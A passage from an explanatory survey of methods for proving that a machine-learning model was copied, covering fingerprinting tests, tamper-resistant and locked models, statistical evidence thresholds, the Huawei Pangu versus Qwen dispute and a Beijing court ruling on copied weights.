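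2. The examiner counts every sequence of three, four or five parts of speech, and averages the counts over each candidate's answers to get a profile of its habits. The 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates are dropped.
3. The examiner measures how far the suspect's answers lie from each profile, then subtracts how far the other candidates' answers lie from it on average. Without this correction, a candidate with a very ordinary style would seem close to everyone.
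4. The candidate with the lowest score, after adjusting for how much its distances normally vary, is the likeliest teacher. If no candidate stands out, the examiner names none.

SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 descendants on each of four sets of questions, two mathematical and two conversational. It also identified R1 as the teacher of the two original students, but not of the base models they started from. An earlier classifier based on the same kind of grammatical patterns found R1 in nine of the 12 descendants on mathematical questions but in only one on conversational questions, so the result depends heavily on how the examiner compares the patterns.

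The 12 descendants also cover one combination of disguises, distillation followed by further training. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without seeing any more of R1's answers, and the traces survived. The other two had seen more R1 answers, so they are a weaker test. The main limitation is that all 12 come from a single teacher and two closely related students. The examiner must also have the real teacher among the candidates.

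### Several alterations at once

Ritch treats the squares of independent changes as roughly additive, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of some combinations. A typical fine-tuned copy is 0.141 from its parent, and rounding a model to 4 bits moved it by 0.258. Together they should give a distance of

$$\sqrt{0.141^2+0.258^2}\approx 0.29,$$

which is barely more than rounding alone. Ritch didn't measure this combination, but by the same reasoning, a little noise on top of fine-tuning would add almost nothing to the disguise.

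Merged models, which blend the weights of several models, also closely resemble their parents. An equal blend of Qwen3-1.7B and its base version was about 0.145 from each, half the distance between the two. Across 32 comparisons of merged models with their parents, the median distances were 0.146 for weights and 0.219 for outputs.

Pruning can give a misleadingly large distance. Three models pruned to have narrower layers had a median weight distance of 1.056 from their originals and an output distance of 2.843, far more than unrelated models, presumably because the cuts had badly damaged them. Ritch examined one pruned version of Qwen3-1.7B more closely and found a distance of 1.034 from the original, even though the remaining weights differed from the original's by only about 0.1%. An examiner who gets a large distance should therefore check whether the weights have changed or some are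 missing.

The hardest case in Ritch's data is pruning followed by distillation. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and then training the smaller model to imitate larger ones. The two pairs of this kind had a median weight distance of 1.565, about the same as Ritch measured between a Llama model and one of Google's Gemma models. Their outputs, at 0.441, were about as close as after continued pretraining. An owner using Spanner alone would have no grounds for suspicion, although AWM still detects a faint resemblance between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

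Zhu and colleagues found a much clearer link by running the models and comparing individual layers. Each neuron in the feed-forward part of a Llama layer computes two numbers, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies them. The examiner runs the same text through both models and matches their neurons twice, once by the gate numbers alone and once by the up numbers alone. The two matchings largely coincide if one layer came from the other, but agree no more than chance if the layers are unrelated.

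Zhu and colleagues used this test to work out which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had supplied the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. For the 3B model, they also identified which neurons Meta had probably kept when it cut the layers from 14,336 neurons to 8,192. These neurons came from all parts of the original layers. So pruning and distillation together had not erased the origin of these models, even though the whole-model distance was close to its maximum. This result doesn't carry over to a student that starts from random weights, because these students started with some of the original's weights.

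Ritch didn't test Spanner against anyone trying to fool it, and warns that an attacker might be able to hide a model's lineage. Zhu and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind on Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2. They replaced the feed-forward part of a layer with a new one that started from random weights and learned to reproduce the old part's outputs, which is distillation on a small scale. Their test still linked the new part to Llama 2, with a score far below anything chance would produce. They did this for each of the model's 32 layers, but only one at a time, so the result doesn't cover a copy with many new layers.

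## Can a network be built so that altering it ruins it?

A disguised copy is useful to a thief only if it still works, so Szentannai and colleagues tried to build a network that breaks when anyone alters it. Their design, MimosaNet, gives the same answers as an ordinary network, but tiny changes to its weights make it useless. A thief would have to leave the weights almost unchanged, so the owner could recognise them.

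Such a network can exist because many different sets of weights compute the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed how to rewrite a network like the digit reader so that its outputs stay the same but the loss valley around its weights becomes as steep as one likes. One way is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. Changing an outgoing weight by 0.01 then has 100 times as much effect as before.

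This trick doesn't help against proportional noise, because the outgoing weight is now 100 times smaller and so is the noise on it. But MimosaNet is sensitive to proportional noise too, because it relies on large numbers that cancel each other out.

### Splitting a neuron

Suppose a hidden neuron outputs 10 for some input and its outgoing weight is 3, so it contributes 30 to a neuron in the next layer. The owner replaces it with two neurons, one with its incoming weights and bias multiplied by 0.01 and the other with them multiplied by 0.99. Because hidden neurons turn negative totals into zero, the two new neurons are active for the same inputs, and for this input they output 0.1 and 9.9. If both kept the outgoing weight of 3, they would contribute 0.3 and 29.7, which add up to 30.

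A thief could easily spot two neurons with the same outgoing weights, and the pair would be no more sensitive to proportional noise than the original neuron. The owner therefore chooses different outgoing weights, such as 30,000 and −300. The contributions become 3,000 and −2,970, which still add up to 30. The sum is also unchanged for every other input, since 0.01 × 30,000 − 0.99 × 300 = 3. But a 1% error in the larger outgoing weight now doubles the sum by adding 30, whereas a 1% error in the original outgoing weight would have added 0.3.

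Szentannai and colleagues do this for a whole layer at once. They find the new outgoing weights by solving linear equations, one for each input to the layer and one for the biases. When the layer has extra neurons, the equations have many solutions, and they look for one in which the weights differ in size by a factor of about a million.

### Neurons that cancel each other

The second ingredient is pairs of what Szentannai and colleagues call deceptive neurons. Both neurons in a pair have the same incoming weights, but their outgoing weights have opposite signs.

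Suppose both neurons in such a pair receive the inputs 2 and 3, with weights of 100 and 200 and no bias. Each neuron outputs 800. With outgoing weights of 5 and −5, they contribute 4,000 and −4,000, which cancel, so the pair has no effect on the network.

Suppose a thief adds 1% noise. In the first neuron, the weight of 200 becomes 202, so the neuron passes on 806 and contributes 4,030. In its twin, the weight of 100 becomes 99, so the twin passes on 798 and contributes −3,990. The pair now adds 40 to the total. The digit reader's totals for the blurry seven were only 2.2 apart in the last layer, so an error of 40 there can decide the label by itself.

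The error is roughly the noise level multiplied by the size of the cancelling contributions. For noise of one part in ten million to matter, those contributions must be about ten million.

A thief could spot the pairs by their identical incoming weights, so Szentannai and colleagues split the deceptive neurons as well. They argue that finding these neurons would then take too long. A layer of 56 neurons has only 1,540 possible pairs, but about 7.6 quadrillion possible groups of 28. Their argument holds if the thief has to try the groups one by one, but a faster method could exist.

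### What happened when they altered it

The first test used a toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Szentannai and colleagues added two hidden neurons by splitting, without any deceptive pairs. They then added 1% noise many times and recorded the outputs for one input. The variance of the first output was 6.1 in the original network and 476 in the enlarged one, and that of the second was 8.4 and 768. The standard deviations were about nine times as large in the enlarged network. The weights printed for that network don't reproduce the original's outputs, so at least one weight seems to be a misprint.

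The effect was far stronger in the digit reader, to which they added 9, 18, 36 or 72 neurons, two thirds of them deceptive. With noise of less than 1%, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. It began to fall when the noise reached about 10⁻⁷ of the size of the weights. (The text calls this figure a ratio, while the caption of a graph calls it a percentage, which would make it 100 times smaller.)

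Further training had the same effect. The network kept its accuracy only while its weights stayed, on average, within about 10⁻⁷ of their starting values. Szentannai and colleagues got similar results with three training methods and several step sizes, both with the original digits and with random labels. This is unsurprising, because a single step at a common learning rate of 0.001 can move a weight about 10,000 times as far as 10⁻⁷.

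In the distillation experiment, students were trained to imitate the fragile networks' hidden layers on a million random inputs. The table shows the students' best accuracy by the number of neurons added to the fragile network and the size of the student's hidden layer.

| Neurons added | Student with 32 | Student with 48 | Student with 64 | Student with 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 64% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
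| 18 | 12% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 36 | 10% | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| 72 | 11% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The deceptive neurons make the hidden layers hard to imitate because their outputs are as large as those of the real neurons. If a student network copies them slightly wrong, their outputs also no longer cancel exactly.

### Why distillation still works

These results don't show that MimosaNet resists distillation in general. A thief can train a student on the network's final answers alone, as Hinton and colleagues did, without imitating the hidden layers. MimosaNet gives the same final answers as the ordinary network, so the student's training data is the same for both and the extra neurons can't hinder its training.

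Fragility does protect against noise, but weight-based tests mostly solve that problem already, since they recognise an ordinary copy even after noise has ruined it. Fragility also does not prevent a thief from reordering the neurons, because this leaves the cancellations intact. The owner therefore still needs a test that can undo the reordering.

### Too fragile for its owner

Computers round numbers, and rounding alone can break a network this sensitive. The usual 32-bit format stores a weight with a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, just below the level at which MimosaNet starts to fail. The two common 16-bit formats are much less precise. Half precision has an error of up to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 5,000 times that level. Most language models are released in bfloat16, which has an error of up to about 4 × 10⁻³, eight times that of half precision. The owner therefore probably couldn't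 store a fragile model in 16 bits, let alone 8 or 4, without ruining it. If the caption is right and the threshold is 10⁻⁹, even 32 bits would be too few.

The arithmetic also varies between machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that ordinary language models can give different answers on different types or numbers of graphics cards, even when they always choose the most probable token. Using 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminates the variation. A fragile network would magnify these small numerical differences, so an honest customer might find that it works on one computer and fails on another.

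It is also unclear whether the design would work for larger networks. Szentannai and colleagues tested only small, fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. They point out that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, is a special case of a fully connected one in which most weights are zero. But a typical convolutional layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has about 37,000 weights, while the fully connected version would have 4.3 billion for a 32-by-32 image.

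Splitting also requires a neuron whose output halves when its incoming weights and bias halve. Most language models use activation functions without this property.

### Blocking further training in a language model

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, got around this limitation by inserting extra layers. Their method, SpecDef, was designed to stop people from training open models for harmful purposes, but it would also obstruct a thief trying to continue training a stolen model. It multiplies the largest singular values (stretching factors) of the matrices in a few layers by a very large number. An extra layer next to each of these layers undoes the scaling, so the model's outputs stay the same.

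The stretching makes the loss curve much more sharply. For a model with one weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta c)\,w.$$

With a curvature $c$ of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step brings the weight a tenth of the way to its optimum at zero. With a curvature of 10,000, each step multiplies the weight by −999, and training diverges. A much smaller learning rate would avoid this, but many language models stop learning at rates below about 10⁻⁶.

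Rosati and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost its knowledge of dangerous biology through an earlier safety treatment. Without SpecDef, 26 to 120 training steps brought the score on a test of that knowledge back above 60%. With singular values multiplied by 10,000 in five layers, every run at all five learning rates ended with at least double the original perplexity, usually within about ten steps. The same factor also made training fail in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Before any further training, the treated Llama scored within one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks, even with a factor of a billion.

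However, Rosati and colleagues found that the model can't be compressed in the usual way, because rounding the weights immediately makes it unstable. They count this as a failed attack, but it also hinders an owner who wants to run the model cheaply. They leave distillation out of their threat model and prove that someone with enough knowledge can restore normal training, though this makes the model larger. They therefore present the method mainly as a way to prevent accidental misuse.

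A model that nobody can fine-tune is also less useful to honest customers. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025) describes a more selective method, which trains a model to collapse when someone fine-tunes it intensively on harmful data but remain usable for legitimate tasks. This would hardly hinder a thief, who could disguise the model by fine-tuning it on any harmless data.

Other researchers have tried to prevent models from being merged. Merging usually works because models fine-tuned from the same parent share a low-loss region. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) rewrites a model's weights so that they are far from the original weights but compute the same outputs, so blending the two sets should fail. This method changes all the weights, so it can't protect a model released only as a small adapter, according to *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026).

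### A lock that only a secret image patch opens

An owner can also make the stolen file useless from the start. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how to lock a finished image model by changing a small number of its weights. The locked model works only if the user puts a secret patch in the corner of each image.

The lock depends on a detector neuron whose incoming weights point in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, almost nothing lines up with a random direction by chance, so ordinary images barely activate the detector. The owner then searches for a patch that activates it strongly.

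A second part, the disruptor, spoils the model's answers until the detector switches it off. Suppose the bias for one label in the last layer is 0.4. The owner replaces it with −30 and connects the detector to that label with a weight of 3.04. When the patch is present, the detector outputs 10, which adds 30.4 and restores the bias to 0.4. Otherwise the detector outputs zero and the bias stays at −30. Removing the detector doesn't help a thief, because the disruptor then stays on.

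Sutton and colleagues tested locks on two image classifiers and two models that locate objects in photographs. The unlocked models performed about as well as the originals. The method needs no training data, so an owner can give each customer a copy with a different lock.

The same detector can serve as a watermark, which Sutton and colleagues call a stain. The owner connects it to a preset label, and the model outputs that label when given the secret input. No ordinary image in their experiments activated a detector as strongly as its secret input did. They also prove limits on how often an ordinary input could do so. One of these limits puts the rate below 0.7% if the owner finds no such input in 100,000 random samples.

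This rate is the share of ordinary inputs that set off the detector in the owner's own model. It differs from the false positive rate of an ownership test, which is the share of models that weren't stolen but are flagged as stolen. An unrelated model with 1,000 labels could still give the preset answer to one secret image by luck, so the owner would need several secret images.

The evidence on continued training is mixed. The supplement to *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* reports that detectors survived fine-tuning and pruning. It also proves that ordinary images will rarely set off the detector after small changes to the weights, but it does not prove that the secret patch will still work. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) warns that locks of this general kind degrade under fine-tuning because they are designed for locked weights that stay fixed. It proposes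 limiting authorised training to a small set of important weights that serve as the key.

Sutton and colleagues didn't test distillation. A thief without the patch could train a student only on the locked model's bad answers. But a thief who obtained the patch, perhaps from a careless customer, could train a student on the good answers, and that student would have no lock. It probably wouldn't have the stain either, unless the training inputs included the secret input.

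Adding a stain after training takes little effort, and Sutton and colleagues warn that anyone with the file, including a thief, can add their own and claim to be the owner. An owner who relies on a stain therefore needs a dated record of it from before the theft.

### A guarantee against small changes

*IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) guarantees that a model's watermark survives any sufficiently small change to the weights, including one designed to remove it. The method is not designed to make an altered model fail.

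1. The owner trains the model to give preset labels to 100 secret images, and adds noise to the weights during this training so that the labels don't depend on their exact values.
2. To test a suspect, the owner makes 10,000 copies of its file and adds different random noise to each.
3. All the copies classify each secret image, and the most common label counts as the suspect's answer.
4. The owner counts how many of the 100 answers match the preset labels.

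The vote is what makes a guarantee possible. A small change to the suspect's weights shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$, the vote is safe against any change shorter than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

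$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 1, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the safe distance is about 1.28, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

For a ResNet-18 network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Jiang and colleagues could guarantee all 100 labels up to a distance of 1.25. The network has about 11 million weights, so a change of this length spread evenly would move each weight by only 0.0004. Their fine-tuned and distilled copies were between about 15 and 18 away from the originals, more than ten times the guaranteed distance.

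Beyond 1.25, the watermark may survive, but this is no longer certain. Even with an ordinary watermark and no voting, a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 copy gave 61% of the preset labels and a distilled one 80%, while none of 50 independent models gave more than 15%. With IPCert, fine-tuned and distilled copies matched more labels than with an earlier method that had a similar guarantee. The distilled copies were about as close to the originals as the fine-tuned ones were, so they may have started from the stolen weights. If so, the 80% is weak evidence that the watermark would survive in a student that starts from random weights.

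IPCert therefore gives firm protection only against small changes, such as light noise. The owner also needs the suspect's file in order to add noise to it, even though the watermark is in the model's answers.

### Keeping the real weights in protected hardware

All these methods assume that the thief has a file containing the whole model. An owner who installs a model on customers' devices can keep part of it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the device's user isn't supposed to be able to read. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) alters some of the weights so that the model performs badly, and keeps the original values and their positions in the protected area. According to *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), this leaves most of the weights exposed, and a thief who finds the altered ones can recover a nearly perfect copy.

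Zheng and colleagues instead scramble all the weights in each protected layer of a convolutional network. Suppose a weight is 7. The method splits it into 1 + 2 × 3, gives the 1 and the 3 to the graphics card, and keeps the multiplier 2 in the protected area. For an input of 10, the graphics card calculates 10 × 1 = 10 and 10 × 3 = 30, and the protected area combines them into 10 + 2 × 30 = 70, the same as 7 × 10. The graphics card also processes decoy weights, and only the protected area can discard them and put the rest back in order. The protected area also hides the input by adding random numbers to it, then subtracts their effect afterwards.

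The graphics card still does most of the computation, and the model's accuracy doesn't change. The scrambled models ran at about 71% of the baseline's speed.

To measure the protection, Zheng and colleagues compared the accuracy of stolen models with the accuracy a thief could achieve by querying the model and training an imitation. With an unprotected file, the thief's accuracy was 2.60 times as high as through queries alone. With the scrambled file, it was 0.56 times as high, so the method can make the file worthless to a thief. But it doesn't make imitation any harder, and a thief can ignore the file and rely on queries, so in practice the ratio can't fall below 1.

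This result assumes that nobody can break into the protected area, and it comes from tests of four image classifiers on small pictures. If the assumption holds, adding noise to the scrambled file or training it further doesn't help the thief, who has no working copy to disguise. Anyone who can use the device normally can still distill the network, and the owner would then have to look for traces in the student.

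## When does resemblance prove that a model was copied?

A test of origin usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high that score must be to call the suspect model a copy. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of accusing developers who trained their own models, but increases the risk of missing copies.

Researchers often compare tests by how many copies each one catches at a false positive rate of 5%. That rate is far too high to support an accusation. Suppose an owner checks 100 models, one of which is a copy, with a test that catches 90% of copies. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test will also flag about five independent models, so a flagged model has only about a 15% chance of being the copy. If the false positive rate were one in 10,000 instead, the chance would be about 99%. A flagged model is also more likely to be a copy if the owner already had a reason to suspect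 it, such as copied code.

### Why independent models resemble each other

Developers who never see each other's weights still train on much of the same text, choose from a small number of architectures and follow the same published methods. In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Ruichong Zhang (2025) separated the effect of shared data from that of shared weights by training four small language models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets, general web text and mathematics. Models with the same starting weights still had clearly matching weights after training, even on different data. Models with the same data but different starting weights developed some similar patterns in their attention layers, but their weights didn't correspond.

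Shared data is a bigger problem for tests that compare what models do. REEF, one such test, compares two models' internal activity on the same inputs. Zhang applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Meta and Alibaba developed separately, and some of the early layers scored above 0.8 out of 1. The choice of inputs also affects the scores. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models in this way, and on one set of inputs their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.64.

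Tests based only on a model's answers can match two different models or fail to recognize the same one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies language models by how often they give each possible one-token answer. At the best balance between these errors across 165 models, each occurred 7.3% of the time. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 27,060 possible comparisons between different models would be false matches. Some of the comparisons are between closely related models, so the false-match rate may be lower for models made independently.

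The company Writer sells a language model called Palmyra X5 as its own and hasn't named a base model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Palmyra's answers were 0.141 away from those of Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba. Two samples from a single model are typically 0.140 apart, so the test can't distinguish Palmyra from Qwen. *Forty Questions* (2026) compared models on 96 questions and found that Palmyra and Qwen were each other's closest match, but it cautions that this doesn't prove one came from the other. Writer charges for 243 input tokens when a user sends Palmyra a one-line question, so hidden instructions may also affect its answers.

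Comparing models' answers can also miss a real descendant. Nvidia openly derived a version of its Nemotron model from Llama 3.3, but that version's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, probably because Nvidia had trained it so much further.

### Counting shared mistakes

Godinot and colleagues named their shared-mistakes test after *Anna Karenina*, which begins with the line that happy families are all alike but unhappy ones differ. The test clears a suspect model if it doesn't repeat the original model's mistake.

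Let $\alpha$ be the accuracy of the owner's model, $\alpha'$ that of the suspect, and $\delta$ the share of all inputs on which they disagree. If the owner picks one of the original's mistakes at random, the probability that it clears an unrelated suspect is

$$\delta_C\ \ge\ \frac{\delta-(1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose the owner's model and an unrelated suspect model are each 90% accurate and disagree on 12% of inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, each model gets 100 wrong, and they disagree on 120. The suspect must be wrong whenever they disagree and the owner's model is right, which can happen at most 100 times. At least 20 of the disagreements must therefore be among the owner's model's 100 mistakes. On a randomly chosen mistake, the suspect has a probability of at least 0.2 of giving a different answer, which clears it. The probability that it matches 20 randomly chosen mistakes in a row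 is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012.

A closer count gives much stronger evidence. Both models make 100 mistakes, so each gets the same number of inputs wrong that the other gets right. The models disagree on all of these inputs, so each model's share is at most half of the disagreements, or 60. At least 60 disagreements must therefore fall on the 100 inputs that the owner's model gets wrong. Testing one of those inputs clears the suspect with a probability of at least 0.6, so 20 matches in a row have a probability of at most 0.4²⁰, about one in 90 million.

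The difference matters because Godinot and colleagues suggest repeating the test and taking a majority vote. An unrelated suspect that matched 80% of the mistakes would almost always be wrongly judged a copy, while one that matched at most 40% would almost always be cleared.

All these figures depend on the 12% disagreement rate, which the owner has to estimate from models known to be independent. Independent models trained on the same images by the same method may disagree less often. If they disagreed on only 4% of inputs, the probability of 20 matches could be as high as 0.012 even by the closer count, and the original formula would give no protection.

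The test can also miss a copy that has been disguised. Godinot and colleagues prove that an exact copy always matches, but an altered copy may not. If further training has changed 30% of the inherited mistakes, the copy has less than a one in 1,000 chance of matching 20 in a row. The owner would have to count matches instead of requiring every one to match. Out of 100 mistakes, this copy should match about 70, while an unrelated model should match at most about 40. A threshold of 55 matches would keep the chances of missing this copy and of accusing an unrelated model each below 0.2%. But the owner doesn't know how much the thief has changed, and a more heavily altered copy could fall below any threshold high enough to protect innocent developers.

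This test did about as well as far more complex ones on two benchmarks, SACBench and ModelReuse, which are collections of stolen and unrelated image classifiers. On ModelReuse's flower photographs, it did better than all of them. Some more complex tests alter ordinary images until they reveal differences between models. Starting instead with images the owner's model got wrong raised the share of copies these tests caught by up to about ten percentage points.

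Godinot and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks. In existing benchmarks, the unrelated models may have been trained on a different dataset altogether, which makes them easy to tell from copies. The people most at risk of a false accusation, however, are competitors who trained on similar data for the same task. Godinot and colleagues also point out that fingerprints, unlike watermarks, have no theoretical guarantee on false positives, so the reliability of a test's error rate depends on the models used to measure it.

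### An exact probability from shuffled neurons

Zhu and colleagues avoid this dependence on a benchmark by testing whether two language models started from independent random weights. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to disprove, is that the models started independently. The p-value is therefore the probability that independent models would match this closely.

They can calculate this probability exactly because the order of a layer's hidden neurons is arbitrary. Random starting weights favour no particular order, and ordinary training treats every neuron alike. Training could therefore just as easily have produced the owner's model with its neurons in any other order. The basic test has three steps:

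1. The examiner measures how closely the owner's weights match the suspect's, position by position.
2. The examiner shuffles the owner's neurons at random, measures the match again, and repeats this 99 times.
3. The examiner ranks the original order among the 100 results. If the models are independent, every rank is equally likely, so the original order comes first with a probability of exactly 1%.

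A p-value of one in a billion would require about a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each neuron in one model with a counterpart in the other, choosing the pairs with the highest total cosine similarity. They then check whether the paired neurons are in the same order. If neuron $i$ is paired with neuron $\pi(i)$ in a layer of $h$ neurons, the rank correlation is

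$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 if every neuron is paired with the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, random pairing produces a standard deviation of 0.01 in $r$, so a correlation of 0.1 is ten standard deviations from chance. A model can therefore change a great deal in further training and still give an extremely small p-value.

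Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2. They found very small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including those with the heavily retrained Llemma. In most of these pairs, both models were fine-tuned from Llama 2 and neither came from the other. A tiny p-value, like a high AWM score, therefore doesn't show which model, if either, was copied from the other.

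The calculation holds however the developer trained the suspect model, so an innocent developer can't fail the test through an unlucky choice of data. But it depends on the owner's file being genuine. An owner could fake a match by reordering their own model's neurons to fit a rival's model, so a court should insist on a copy of the owner's file from before the dispute.

*SELF* demonstrates a related danger with HuRef, an older test that combines a model's weights with a choice of input tokens. The researchers chose tokens that made the fingerprints of two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, look very similar, without changing either model. A neutral examiner should therefore choose any inputs, or the accuser should commit to them before seeing the suspect model.

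Exact p-values are little use if the suspect's developer may have altered the model on purpose, because a copy with reordered neurons can pass as independent. Zhu and colleagues' other test, which matches neurons by their gate and up numbers, can still detect such a copy, but they can't prove that its scores are true p-values. On 141 independent pairs of models, the scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. This is good evidence for a false positive rate of about 5%, but 141 pairs are far too few to confirm a rate of one in a million.

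### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights, of which about 16 billion are active for each token. A group calling itself HonestAGI soon accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5 14B, which Alibaba had already published. The accusation was therefore about undisclosed reuse rather than a break-in. HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argues that Huawei upcycled the smaller model and then trained the result further.

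One test compares how widely the weights are spread in each layer of two models. It calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention matrices, which gives each model four curves showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The test then rescales the curves, stretches the shorter ones if the models have different numbers of layers, and calculates the correlation between the two models' curves.

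| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves were also nearly identical for several pairs of models documented as related, including Llama 3.1 70B and a version that Nvidia fine-tuned, and there were strong similarities between a small Qwen model and the larger one that Alibaba upcycled from it. Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, so if the accusation is right, the pattern survived a very large amount of further training.

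Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said it had developed Pangu in-house and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend hardware rather than continuing to train another company's model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code from other language models but said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright, as Zhang Yushuo (2025) reports in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

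The accusation disappeared from GitHub, but the debate continued. Some commenters on Chinese developer forums argued that the standard deviation of the weights isn't enough to show that two models are related, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Their objection is reasonable, because the statistic reduces a matrix of millions of weights to one number, and any two curves that rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly. The comparison also covered only twelve models, which form 66 pairs, too few to show how often independent models reach a correlation of 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9.

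Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested the statistic on a larger collection of more than 110 pairs. It gave high scores to models with a common base, but its scores for independently developed models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series. Their own measure uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix, which is proportional to the standard deviation if the weights average zero. It also covers the feed-forward layers, and it separated the groups better. Models of different sizes from the same series scored higher than independent ones, so the spread of the weights probably reflects a developer's training methods as well as any inherited weights. The original statistic can also miss related models, as it did in the AWM comparison.

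HonestAGI had responded to its critics with more comparisons, which the user sweetsky123 included when reposting the accusation in *LLM-Fingerprint*. They include similar patterns in the attention layers' biases. Qwen models used such biases up to version 2.5, while most other open models had dropped them. According to the page, one or two overlaps could be a coincidence, but Pangu has too many. But several overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem if a single cause, such as a borrowed design or similar training methods, could produce them all.

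Ruichong Zhang published a stronger test of the same two models in August 2025. Pangu and Qwen have different vocabularies, but they share 101,486 tokens. Zhang calculated the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings for these tokens onto the other's.

Independent models may well place related words in similar arrangements, so a good rotation can exist between them. But the numbering of the positions in an embedding is as arbitrary as the order of the neurons, so that rotation should mix all the positions together. If one model inherited the other's weights, each position should instead correspond mainly to a single position in the other model. Zhang pairs up the positions and adds the rotation's entries for those pairs. The total, $c$, can't exceed the number of positions, $n$, and the p-value is roughly at most

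$$n!\,e^{-c^2/2}.$$

The factor $n!$ accounts for the examiner picking the best of all possible pairings. For Qwen2.5 14B, which has 5,120 positions, this bound stays above 1 until $c$ reaches about 278, so any lower score is no evidence of copying. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862. Zhang reports a p-value of 10⁻³²²²³⁷³ and similarly strong matches in the attention and feed-forward layers.

That p-value assumes perfect arithmetic and perfectly random rotations, so it shouldn't be taken literally. Zhang warns that numerical errors could, in an unlucky case, halve the score, but half would still be about 1,931, seven times the level at which a score starts to count as evidence. The test also found no significant match within two pairs of separately developed models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2). Zhang's experiment with the four small models is further evidence that this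 kind of match comes from shared weights, not shared data.

Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. Borrowed code could explain a shared design, but not weights that correspond position by position. The test can't show which model was copied, so the conclusion also relies on Pangu having come out about nine months later. The match doesn't show whether the weights came directly from Qwen2.5 14B or through another model derived from it.

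The original accusation rested on a weak statistic, but Zhang's result is hard to reconcile with training from scratch. Huawei issued its denial before that analysis, so the denial doesn't address it. Early saved versions of Pangu could help settle the matter. They should not match Qwen if Huawei trained the model from random weights, but if it upcycled Qwen, the earliest versions should match most closely.

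### What a court in Beijing accepted

In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided a case in which one company had used another's model weights. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns selfies and videos into animated characters. The training data were drawings it had commissioned from artists and matching real-life images. Yiruike, another company, then added a similar effect to its app, B612. Douyin sued, claiming that the two models had very similar architectures and weights.

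The court compared Yiruike's model with Douyin's and found the architecture and the data in the convolutional layers nearly identical, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. The court concluded that Yiruike had used Douyin's architecture and weights directly and without permission, and upheld the earlier judgment against Yiruike.

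Douyin didn't need a p-value, because close agreement between the weights of two separately trained networks would be extraordinary. Once Douyin had shown such agreement, Yiruike needed to offer another explanation. An innocent company might have been able to show that both models started from the same public network, or produce records of its own training. A similar architecture alone would have been much weaker evidence, because independent developers often use the same published designs.

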